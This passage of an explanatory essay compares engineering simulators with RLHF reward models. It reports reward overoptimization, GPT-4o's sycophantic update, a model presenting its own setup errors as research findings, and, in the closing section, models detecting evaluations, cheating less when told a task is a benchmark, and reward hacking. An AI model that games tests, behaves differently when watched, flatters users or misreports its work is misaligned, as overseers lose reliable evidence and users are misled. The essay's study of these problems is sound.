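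AI judges could serve as an intermediate-fidelity model, since their labels cost less than a cent each. Suppose an AI judge gives the new policy a 62 per cent win rate over many thousands of pairs. If, on a subset that people also label, the AI judge again gives 62 per cent and people give 54, the developers subtract 8 points. Engineers apply the same additive correction to low-fidelity simulations. If the AI judge and the people disagree on a fifth of the pairs, the correction reduces the number of human labels needed for a given precision by only about a fifth. This estimate is also an inference rather than a published result.

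### Repeated rounds of preference collection

In practice, developers collect new preferences after each stage of training, retrain the reward model on them, and train the policy again. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) traces this approach to a team whose reward model had been trained on too few high-scoring answers, the same shortage that affected the inductor surrogates.

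Wolf and colleagues studied four rounds of such training, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of people. The policy had 410 million parameters and the reward models 70 or 160 million. In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 instructions twice, and the gold model chose the better answer of each pair. Overoptimization decreased from round to round as the reward models came closer to the gold model. The gains became small after three rounds for most versions of the method, and some overoptimization remained after four.

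They compared several ways of carrying information from one round to the next. Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked much better than using only the latest ones or a fixed-size mixture. Part of that advantage may come from the amount of data rather than how recent it is. The first reward model was trained on only 1,000 comparisons, and in Gao and colleagues' experiments, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance.

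The choice of starting policy also mattered. Restarting from the original model in each round was reliable but limited how far the policy could improve. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover if they had overoptimized early on. A trust-region method would have rejected the bad update and returned to the last good policy. Iterated training has no such step because it uses the new labels only to retrain the reward model, not to decide whether to keep the policy.

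In this study, both answers in a pair came from the same policy, so the comparisons could not show whether the policy had improved. If one answer came from the checkpoint and the other from the new policy, developers could use the same labels first to calculate r and then to train the reward model. This is also an inference, and the reward model might learn less from these pairs about fine differences between the new policy's answers.

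### Updating a reward model without new labels

Because labels are expensive, some researchers have tried to keep the reward model up to date without them. Huang, Xia and colleagues presented one such method, R2M, in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (January 2026). Their reward model takes as input both the answer and the policy's hidden states, which are the internal numbers the policy computes while processing a text. After each policy update, R2M pairs the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt and trains a small part of the reward model on them as preference pairs.

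The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy on AlpacaEval 2, a test in which a language model judge compares answers. The second column corrects for the judge's preference for long answers.

| Training method | Win rate | Win rate corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 22.6% | 22.9% |
| Fixed reward model | 30.2% | 28.4% |
| Reward model updated on its own rankings, without hidden states | 31.8% | 31.0% |
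| R2M | 38.2% | 34.5% |

R2M's answers were also shorter than those of the policy trained on a fixed reward model, so length doesn't explain the gain. On separate preference data, the accuracy of R2M's reward model rose from 69.2 per cent before the run to 78.6 per cent after it, while the fixed reward model's accuracy was 72.3 per cent. These results suggest that the hidden states contain useful information.

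R2M does not check the reward model against anything more accurate. If the reward model overrates an answer and ranks it first, the program labels that answer as better and trains the reward model to score it even higher. A trust-region ratio calculated from these labels would be meaningless, because it would compare the reward model's predictions with labels derived from those same predictions. R2M may make errors less common, but developers would still need outside judgements to detect the ones that remain.

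### Calibrating with a few gold scores

A small number of trusted scores can be enough if they are used to set only a few parameters. In *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (May 2026), Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino combine several models by taking a weighted sum of their scores for an answer. They choose the weights that give the highest average gold reward on 200 calibration questions. The method selects among answers a language model has already written, so it improves on best-of-n sampling but does not train a policy.

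In one experiment, a model that reads images answered multiple-choice science questions with help from an artificial reward model whose accuracy the researchers could set. When they set it below about 40 per cent, roughly the level of guessing, the calibration gave the reward model a negative weight, so a high reward counted against an answer. This improved the system's accuracy.

In another experiment, four small language models scored answers to school mathematics problems. When the weakest model wrote the answers, 43.7 per cent were correct. Choosing among them with the four models' scores weighted equally raised accuracy to 55.5 per cent, and choosing the top answer with calibrated weights raised it to 62.8 per cent. When the strongest model wrote the answers, calibrated weights raised accuracy from 81.5 to 84.3 per cent, and equal weights did just as well.

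Two hundred questions were enough because the calibration had only two weights to set in the first experiment and four in the second. With so few weights, it could not correct a reward model that was wrong in different ways on different kinds of answer. Two hundred questions can also supply far more than 200 gold scores, because the method can use the score of every candidate answer, and the mathematics experiment generated up to 200 per question. A program can score these answers with very little computation by comparing each with the known solution, but people would have to make 40,000 judgements to score 200 answers to each of 200 questions. If developers used the calibrated score to train a policy, they would probably have to repeat the calibration as the policy's answers changed, though Wang and colleagues did not test this.

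## Physical tests, safety margins and human judgement

Kenway and Martins checked their wings on finer meshes but used the same equations on all of them, so the checks could not reveal physics missing from those equations. A physical test includes whatever physics the simulations omit, because it uses real air, metal or silicon.

### What a physical test adds

In a wind tunnel, engineers blow air past a scale model and measure the forces on it. These measurements include the effects of real turbulence, which flow solvers usually only approximate. A flight test uses the aircraft itself, with its engines running and its wings bending under load. Chip companies make a trial batch of a new chip and measure it on a test bench. The results reflect layout parasitics and manufacturing variation, which a circuit simulation may have left out.

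The conditions of a test can still differ from those in service. The flow around a wing depends on its Reynolds number:

Reynolds number = air density × speed × chord / viscosity of the air

The Reynolds number is proportional to the wing's chord, the distance from its front to its back, so a one-twentieth-scale model in ordinary air at the aircraft's own speed has only a twentieth of the aircraft's Reynolds number. Air that would turn turbulent near the front of the real wing may flow smoothly over much of the model, which changes the drag and the point where the flow separates. Engineers can raise the Reynolds number by cooling or pressurizing the air, but the tunnel walls and the model's support also disturb the flow. A flight test avoids these errors, but changing the wing is very expensive once the company has built an aircraft.

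### Knockdown factors for thin shells

Thin-walled cylinders show how far a test result can fall below theory. Aircraft designers began to use thin load-bearing shells in the late 1920s, and researchers soon found that some cylinders buckled at only 10 per cent of the theoretical load. According to NASA's *Buckling of Thin-Walled Circular Cylinders* (2020), results also varied widely between nominally identical cylinders tested by the same researcher. The main cause was small imperfections in shape, but nobody had an adequate theory of them at first. Engineers needed a usable figure anyway, so they multiplied the theoretical load by a knockdown factor, γ:

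design strength = γ × theoretical buckling load

They set γ at the lower edge of the test results. If ten cylinders failed at 30 to 65 per cent of their theoretical loads, γ would be 0.30, and a new cylinder with a theoretical load of 1,000 kilonewtons would be rated to carry 300. For plain cylinders squeezed along their axis, γ is typically a quarter or a third unless the walls are extremely thin. If γ is one third, the theoretical load has to be three times the load the cylinder must carry.

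NASA published its guidance in 1965 and revised it in 1968. Engineers used it successfully for the Space Shuttle's solid rocket boosters and external tank, and later for the Space Launch System. But the old factors can make modern rockets heavier than necessary, because many of the cylinders tested to derive them were made with outdated processes. The original guidance also had no relevant data for composite cylinders or for large metal ones with ribs machined into the wall, so designers had to extrapolate.

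The 2020 revision keeps the factors but also describes how to calculate new ones from detailed simulations that include effects the classical theory ignores.

| Effect | Typical influence on the buckling load |
|---|---|
| Bending near restrained ends, in cylinders without ribs | 10–20% lower |
| Slightly uneven loading, by itself | 3–5% lower |
| The same uneven loading, once the simulation includes measured imperfections in shape | Less than 1% |
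| Flexible end supports like those in laboratory tests | Usually less than 2% |
| Gaps between strips of material, in very thin composite cylinders | 2–11% lower |

If engineers carefully measure a cylinder's shape, supports and loading and put them into the simulation, its predictions generally come within 5 per cent of the test results. For a cylinder that doesn't exist yet, they can use measurements of similar ones, since each manufacturing process leaves a characteristic pattern of imperfections. A cylinder made of eight curved panels, for example, tends to have eight shallow waves around its circumference. As a shortcut, engineers often assume that the imperfection has the shape of a buckling mode. NASA considers this useful mainly for qualitative insight, because real imperfections usually have other shapes.

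The new approach still depends on physical tests, but uses them to check the method of analysis. *Buckling Test and Analysis of the 8-Foot-Diameter Sandwich Composite Cylinder Test Article* describes one such test, from December 2017. Once a series of tests has validated the method, engineers can use it to calculate factors for cylinders that nobody has tested.

A knockdown factor γ that is the same for every design adds a margin but doesn't change how the designs rank, so the one with the highest theoretical load also has the highest design strength. The optimizer can still select a cylinder whose buckling modes coincide, and that cylinder may be more sensitive to imperfections than any in the tests. In that case γ would no longer be a safe lower limit.

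### Circuits that depended on their surroundings

Engineers can also test candidate designs physically during the search. In *Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences*, Thompson, Harvey and Husbands recommend this for some evolved circuits because adequately simulating semiconductor physics may take as long as a real trial, or may not be feasible. They evolved a small circuit that steered a robot away from walls by turning its sonar echoes into motor commands. The circuit tolerated a fault in any single bit of its memory. They write that the method's main drawback is the large number of trials.

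Adrian Thompson later gave an evolutionary search much more freedom. It had to design a circuit that could tell a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz one, using up to 100 cells of a chip that software can rewire. Each candidate ran on a real chip and received half-second bursts of both tones. The circuits had no clock, the regular signal that synchronizes the parts of a digital circuit. The final circuit performed almost perfectly and was considerably smaller than a conventional design would have been.

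The circuit did worse on another chip of the same model. Warming or cooling the chip shifted the frequencies the circuit could tell apart. Some cells had no connection to the rest of the circuit, yet when Thompson and a colleague held those cells' outputs constant, the circuit occasionally gave wrong answers. Those cells lay along the paths of signals whose timing was critical. Neither a simulation of the circuit nor a copy built from separate chips worked. Thompson and his colleague never fully explained how the circuit measured the length of a pulse, but suspected that some unknown stray capacitance slowly charged or discharged during the pulse.

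The score contained no simulation error, because the circuit did separate the tones on the chip that Thompson used. But it did not measure whether the circuit worked on other chips or at other temperatures, much as Drela's first airfoil objective left out other lift values. Testing every candidate on several chips at several temperatures would add those conditions but multiply the number of trials. A circuit could also pass a short trial and change its behaviour hours later, though Thompson and his colleague thought this unlikely here because every cycle of the input reset the circuit.

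Jon Bird and Paul Layzell had a stranger result when they tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that generates its own regular signal. Hackaday's *How To Evolve A Radio* describes the equipment, a board on which a computer could connect ten transistors in any combination. The score rewarded a strong output at 25 kilohertz. The winning circuits amplified signals from nearby equipment instead of generating their own, apparently using the board's wiring as an antenna. Such a circuit could stop working if someone switched that equipment off.

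Unlike Thompson's circuit, these circuits did not do the intended job even on the test bench. A simulator that left out radio waves could not have produced them. Physical testing avoids errors in a simulator's equations, but it adds physical effects that an optimizer can exploit.

### Inside and outside the search loop

A test is inside the search loop if its results determine which designs the optimizer tries next. Both circuit searches used their tests this way, so a weakness in the test could influence every round of selection. A test outside the loop is run only on the finished design. The search cannot have adapted the design to the faults of a test it never used, so passing that test is much stronger evidence that the design works.

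A final test gradually loses this advantage if a team keeps revising the design and retesting it. Suppose a test wrongly passes 5 per cent of bad designs, and each bad design has an independent chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes then rises with every bad design the team submits.

| Designs submitted | Chance that at least one bad design passes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 40% |
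| 20 | 64% |
| 50 | 92% |

The cost of a trial chip or a flight test discourages this, but developers can repeat a cheap test of a language model many times.

The final test also needs to measure something that the search did not. The 45-corner check by Kong and colleagues does not meet this requirement, because it used the same simulator as the search.

### What could play this part for a language model

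Some of a language model's output can be tested in a laboratory. Linford (2026), in *OpenAI protein designs cross a threshold from prompt to lab*, reports that 35 of 322 (11 per cent) laboratory-made proteins shaped by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 attached to their targets. A persuasive description cannot make a protein bind more tightly. Most answers cannot be tested this way, so developers have to rely on substitutes.

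| Substitute | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Review by experts | Faults that nobody listed in advance | It is slow, and a convincing answer can mislead an expert too |
| A trial with a small group of users | Problems with real questions and long conversations | Users may like an answer that harms them later |
| The outcome of a real task | Whether the work served its purpose | Many outcomes are unclear or take years to appear |

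Developers could also use a knockdown factor. If past updates delivered at least a fifth of the gain that the reward model predicted, developers could count a predicted gain of 20 points as 4. This is an inference rather than a tested method, and it has a serious flaw. A thin shell always carries some load, so a low enough positive factor is safe, but no positive factor is safe for an update that makes the model worse. Data from earlier updates may also be a poor guide to a policy that has moved further from its starting point, just as tests of old metal cylinders are a poor guide to composite ones.

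### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version was too agreeable. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

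The update generally did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations. In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small group of users and compares the results, people seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers, however, felt that the model's behaviour was "slightly off". They were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody had asked them to look for and no evaluation before release measured. OpenAI chose the positive figures over these subjective doubts and released the update.

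One of the changes added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and acknowledges that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. The A/B test also counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and usage. Although the test came after training, it shared a bias with one of the training rewards. If users approve of flattery, rewarding their approval trains the model to flatter them, and the same approval then improves its test results.

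Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, so those tests did not reveal the problem. Similarly, separate checks of the buckling column's two limits had missed their interaction. OpenAI calls its account an early assessment, and training may not have been the only cause. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes an OpenAI model designer who said the update launched with a system message, a set of standing instructions, that had unintended effects.

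OpenAI has since promised to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also planned sycophancy evaluations and an optional trial phase in which volunteers give feedback before release. The expert testers were right in this case, but OpenAI doesn't say how often they had felt uneasy about updates that proved harmless, so we can't tell how much weight their doubts deserve.

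### Real work graded by hand

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports on an attempt to judge language models by the standards the research group Epoch AI applies to its own staff. The tasks include designing graphics and planning research projects. Graders use a list of requirements for each task, and a score of 100 per cent means Epoch could hand the task over to the model. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65 per cent. All of their work would have needed revision or been rejected if an employee had submitted it.

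The graders found errors that a quick look could miss. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the text limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, which a judge who read only the written conclusion might have found interesting.

Epoch also publishes an index that combines the results of many benchmarks. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gives GPT-6 Astra 166 on this index and Fable 5.1 164, so the two were close on the index as well as in the hand grading. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the next versions also roughly tied on the index, but that in the hand grading GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. None of the six models tested met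 Epoch's standard for employees.

Hong and colleagues suggest that benchmarks can diverge from real work because most contain tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models to do well on them. When a benchmark guides training, a high score on it becomes weaker evidence of general ability.

The 17-point gap is imprecise. The October round used 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). If the November round was similar in size, and the gap between the two models had a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks, the average gap would be uncertain by about 15 points either way. The tasks also come from a single organisation, whereas *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology. Epoch's result is good evidence that the index misses something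 about Epoch's work, but not that Fable 5.2 is the better model everywhere.

The Remote Labor Index is a broader test, measuring how often AI systems can complete freelance projects from start to finish in fields including architecture, animation and data analysis. Import AI (2026) reports that the best success rate rose from 2.5 per cent in October 2025 to 16.1 per cent in July 2026. In the July runs, a second AI agent reviewed the work as a demanding client might, and the first agent then revised it. However, The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* notes that none of the three published examples of Fable 5's work would pass as finished. The reviewer's criticism therefore did not guarantee professional work, though three examples are too few to show how much it helped.

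### Are human judges a test or another model?

Let H be the score that human judges would give, on the same scale as the reward model's score S and the true quality T. Then

S − T = (S − H) + (H − T)

Suppose training raises S by 10, H by 8 and T by only 3. Fresh human comparisons would reveal the 2 points of false improvement between S and H, but not the 5 between H and T, because the judges share that error. Repeated relabelling therefore keeps the reward model close to the judges but cannot correct the judges' own errors. In this respect, human judgement is another model that an optimizer can exploit, and the GPT-4o update suggests this can happen in a real product.

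Human judges can also do things that a fixed score cannot. Epoch's graders could inspect how a model reached its conclusion, and OpenAI's testers noticed something odd that they could not name. A reward model can only apply what it learned from earlier comparisons. Replacing people with AI judges could lose some of this benefit, since Hong found that the models preferred their own output to better human work.

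Human judges probably provide a better test when they can check an answer's claims and when their verdicts haven't already shaped the model. A judge who runs a program or traces a quotation to its source relies less on how convincing the answer sounds. But if OpenAI turned its testers' sense that something was "off" into a training reward, the policy would learn to write answers that those testers don't find odd, whether or not the answers had improved. The same could happen more slowly if developers kept revising a model until the testers stopped objecting. A separate group of judges would give stronger evidence if the training team saw only their final pass or fail, though the team would still have to limit how often it tried again. This proposal is an inference from the engineering cases.

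## How far the comparison between simulators and reward models holds

Trust-region checks, critics trained on the data and final tests by separate judges all come from engineering. The argument for using them on language models has five premises:

1. Both optimizers raise an approximate score.
2. Developers can buy a more trustworthy evaluation.
3. The errors in the score have a known structure.
4. Developers can restrict the search without losing the answers they want.
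5. Testing a model doesn't change how it behaves.

### Both optimizers raise an approximate score

Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, make the most direct published case for the comparison. They study learned simulators, which are neural networks that predict how a machine will respond to each action. They call the reward model a "perfect analogy", with human intent in place of the real world. For both, they propose to minimize the largest error that any policy could exploit:

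largest value, over all policies, of |true value of the policy − predicted value|

Dann and colleagues' method trains a second program to find situations that the learned simulator predicts badly, collects real data there and retrains the simulator. On five control tasks, it cut the error in the most sensitive situations, such as a foot hitting the ground, by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20 compared with ordinary training. In a separate four-task test, policies trained only in the learned simulators came close to the best possible performance, while the usual method failed on three tasks. The "real world" in these experiments was a standard physics simulator, and Dann and colleagues leave language models to future work.

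One objection to the comparison is that RLHF has no true reward function. An aircraft has a definite drag whether or not anyone measures it, but the helpfulness of an answer can depend on who asked. The comparison can still hold, because it only requires that some answers be clearly worse than their scores suggest. For example, a medical note with an invented blood pressure is bad whoever reads it. The true performance of an aircraft also depends partly on choices, such as how much weight to give each flight condition.

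The missing reward function causes more trouble in practice. A simulator's error can be computed by comparing its prediction with what happened, so a program can search for large errors directly. A reward model's error is unknown until someone judges the answer. The version Dann and colleagues propose for RLHF therefore searches for high reward and asks people to correct the results. Some of those answers will be good, so labelling them won't reveal an error.

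### Buying a better evaluation

Human judgements are cheap compared with wind-tunnel time, and a language model can cheaply produce thousands of answers to choose from. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of answers to their own past ChatGPT questions, where one answer drew on stored facts about the person and the other did not. They earned $14 an hour for a session of about half an hour, so the 972 main judgements cost roughly 60 cents each in wages.

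Ten people repeated 75 of the comparisons three days later and preferred the same answer 68 per cent of the time. The figure was 74 per cent where their first preference had been strong and 59 per cent where it had been slight. Suppose that a person reports a settled preference correctly with probability q, independently each time. The two judgements then agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)²

which equals 0.68 when q is 0.8. With that much noise, developers would need about three times as many labels to measure a gain in win rate equally well. They can afford this, because random errors average out.

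Systematic errors in human ratings do not average out. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often give ratings without a settled view, especially on unfamiliar or moral questions. In experiments on two preference data sets, removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 per cent of prompts and moved average ratings by 13 points on a 100-point scale. Even consistent raters may judge different things, with one always taking "helpful" to mean informative and another always taking it to mean emotionally supportive.

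Some disagreement between raters may have no correct resolution. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) reviews evidence that it can come from ambiguous wording or different values rather than from mistakes. Averaging conflicting judgements can damage the reward model. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) found that mixing pairs with opposite preferences led reward models to rely on irrelevant cues such as text format. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) instead trains the reward model to predict a standard deviation along with the average reward. The standard deviation shows how much raters disagree, so it can be small when they all make the same mistake.

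Clearer instructions help raters agree. Raters for *Omni-Reward* (2025) worked from explicit written criteria and reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.70, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers still discarded 15 per cent of the samples because the raters could not agree. A reward model trained on the remaining samples has no data on the discarded cases, though a policy may still produce similar answers.

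Answers that are too hard to judge cause a more serious problem. Suppose a polished but wrong proof fools 55 per cent of raters. If 101 raters vote independently, the majority will be right only about 16 per cent of the time. If each rater were right 60 per cent of the time, the majority would be right 98 per cent of the time. More labels improve the verdict only when raters are right more often than not. AI judges don't automatically solve this, because they can agree with one another by sharing an error. *TaP* (2025) reports that AI judges agreed more than 90 per cent of the time and people nearly 80 per cent.

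This premise still holds for many everyday answers. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, and raters can check a difficult answer in parts. But engineers can usually list a wind tunnel's errors and estimate their size, while developers may not even know whether their raters are right more than half the time on a hard question.

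### Is there a law for the error?

Mesh error follows a rule that engineers can use to correct their results. For many solvers, it falls roughly with the square of the cell width. If f₁ is the result on one mesh and f₂ the result on a mesh with cells half as wide, then

exact solution ≈ f₂ − (f₁ − f₂) / 3

The four meshes that Kenway and Martins used for their wings form two pairs. In each pair, the finer mesh has eight times as many cells as the coarser one, so its cells are half as wide. For the original wing, the coarser and finer meshes gave 269.76 and 234.87 counts of drag in the first pair, and 249.47 and 231.15 in the second. As an illustration, the formula gives estimates of 223 counts from the first pair and 225 from the second. The estimates differ by only 2 counts, although the four results span nearly 40.

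Reward models also show regular patterns, but researchers have found them by experiment and can't be sure they will continue. Gao and colleagues saw overoptimization shrink smoothly as reward models grew. *SimHack* (2026) uses a few reference training runs to predict when reward hacking will become dominant in a run with different settings, such as another model size or learning rate. Its predictions were reasonably accurate and usually ranked the settings correctly. Developers can use them to help choose a training run, but not to correct the score of an individual answer.

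A formula can correct one known bias. HealthBench Professional, a test of answers to clinicians' questions, tends to reward length, so OpenAI (2026) adjusts the scores in its GPT-6 Astra system card:

adjusted score = raw score − 1.47 × (length in characters − 2,000) / 500

Correcting for length lowers Astra's score from 68.2 to 64.7, because its answers averaged 3,185 characters. This correction suits a test that developers don't use to guide training. If they trained a policy on the adjusted score, the error could move from length to another feature, an effect called reward bias substitution.

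Developers could run the equivalent of a mesh-refinement study by training reward models on more and more labels and checking whether the resulting policies stop changing. At best, the reward models would converge on the raters' verdicts, including any shared mistakes. Reward models also have no counterpart to the conservation of mass. Developers can require consistency, for example that a judge's verdict not depend on which answer comes first, but a judge that always favours flattery would pass that check. These limits are inferences, not published findings.

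What theory offers instead is a condition on where developers collect labels. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, use a few trusted labels to correct a cheap AI judge before training a policy on it. With β as the weight of the KL penalty, they prove that

shortfall ≤ C × variance of the remaining error / (2β)

The shortfall is how much worse the policy scores than one trained on the true reward, when both are scored on true reward minus the KL penalty. The variance is measured over the kinds of answer chosen for labelling. C is larger when those answers cover less of what a trained policy might write. If an answer has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being chosen for labelling but makes up half of the policy's output, C is at least 500, and a low average error gives little protection against a large shortfall.

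To keep C small, the researchers choose answers from an "envelope", which gives extra weight to answers that training against some slightly different reward would favour. In one experiment, a small model wrote medical notes and an AI judge scored them for completeness. The judge overrated notes with invented vital signs, such as blood pressure. The researchers used eight labelled notes to revise the judge's instructions, then trained the model.

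| Source of the eight labelled notes | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Ordinary notes from the starting model | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Notes from the envelope | 1.0% | 0.658 |

The envelope prevented most of the harm, though quality barely rose above its starting level. A stronger language model stood in for the physicians who would normally review such notes. The theory also assumes that the true reward is close to the judge's, and Dandapanthula and colleagues acknowledge that developers usually can't verify this. An engineer can measure how fast mesh error shrinks, but a developer using this theory has to assume the size of the judge's error.

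### Software tests and proof checkers

Some rewards resemble a simulator much more closely. A proof checker, for example, is a program that checks whether every step of a proof follows from the axioms and earlier steps. It can reliably judge a proof too long for any person to judge. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new model took 30 hours to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means writing it in a form that a program can check.

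The remaining errors are mostly missing requirements. A checker can't verify that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. If someone accidentally states a theorem about whole numbers that are both even and odd, any conclusion about them is provable, because no such numbers exist. A person still has to read the statement, but that is far easier than reading the whole proof.

Software tests cover only the inputs that someone chose, just as an airfoil's objective covers only certain operating points. A program may pass every test and still fail on other inputs. Li, Huyse and Padula described a remedy for airfoils in which the operating points are moved at random, and developers can do the same with test inputs. If a faulty program fails on 1 per cent of inputs, 300 fresh random tests will miss the fault about 5 per cent of the time. Random inputs help only if the tests can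 detect a wrong output.

Wang and colleagues point out that automatic checkers, like learned judges, leave out part of what people want. The difference between them still matters when borrowing engineering methods, because a checker has no fitted surrogate whose errors grow on unfamiliar inputs. Developers can therefore concentrate on finding missing requirements. But a checker can't replace a learned judge for assessing tone or tact.

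### Restricting the search

MOJITO could exclude unfamiliar circuits because engineers already had plenty of good building blocks. Developers sometimes want answers that the starting model would hardly ever write. A policy that always gives an answer with a starting probability of p has a KL divergence of

log(1 / p)

If a trained model always gives an answer that the reference model would give one time in a million, the KL divergence between them for that prompt is about 13.8 nats. A correct new proof and a string of nonsense may both be that unlikely under the reference model, and the KL penalty would be the same for both.

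Engineers also lose some good designs when they restrict the search. A density filter, for example, would remove the fine members from a long bridge even where they improve the design. Engineers accept this loss when the remaining designs are good enough, and the same reasoning applies to language models because most everyday questions don't need a rare answer. A restriction can also be better targeted than a KL penalty, as when a formal proof language rules out invalid steps but still allows new ideas.

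*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* gives a small example, from ordinary conversation, of a restriction that did not make a model's answers less popular. When the model was told to use personal facts only if they would meaningfully improve the answer, people preferred the personalized answer in 43 per cent of comparisons and the plain one in 41 per cent. When it was encouraged to use such facts whenever possible, the figures were 35 and 49 per cent. The restriction was an instruction rather than a limit on training.

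### A wing cannot recognize a wind tunnel

Recent language models can often tell when they are being tested, whereas a wing responds to the air in the same way whether or not engineers are measuring it. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) warn in *EvalDetectBench* that this ability undermines the validity of evaluations if models behave differently in real use.

Developers have described their models' ability to recognize when they are being tested. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5, the model's internal representations appear largely able to distinguish evaluations from real use, although the effects on behaviour have been modest so far. Willison (2025) quotes the card for Claude Haiku 4.5, in which Anthropic withheld full results for one group of tests because the model so often recognized them. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game'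 safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

It is less clear how much this distorts the results. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which reports signs that test awareness shaped a substantive choice in 43 per cent of audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema objects that the card doesn't report how far, or in which direction, the awareness changed the model's behaviour.

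*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an informal experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated on a task 34 per cent of the time, but only 7 per cent when the prompt said that the task belonged to a benchmark. For Fable 5.1, the rate went from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Regulators responded by testing cars on the road as well. People had written that software deliberately, and investigators could look for it. But a language model can recognize tests without anyone programming it to, and it may respond to signs of a test that its developers never noticed. Wang and colleagues argue that once models can reason about how they are evaluated,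 reward hacking is no longer a collection of separate bugs.

The objection applies to predictions about future behaviour more than to checks on finished work. A proof that passes a checker is valid whether or not the model recognized the test, and the same goes for an answer that an expert verifies before anyone uses it. But if a model behaves honestly in a thousand test conversations, developers still have to show that it would do the same in conversations it doesn't think are tests. More tests of the same kind would measure the rate of honest behaviour more precisely without showing that it holds in real use.
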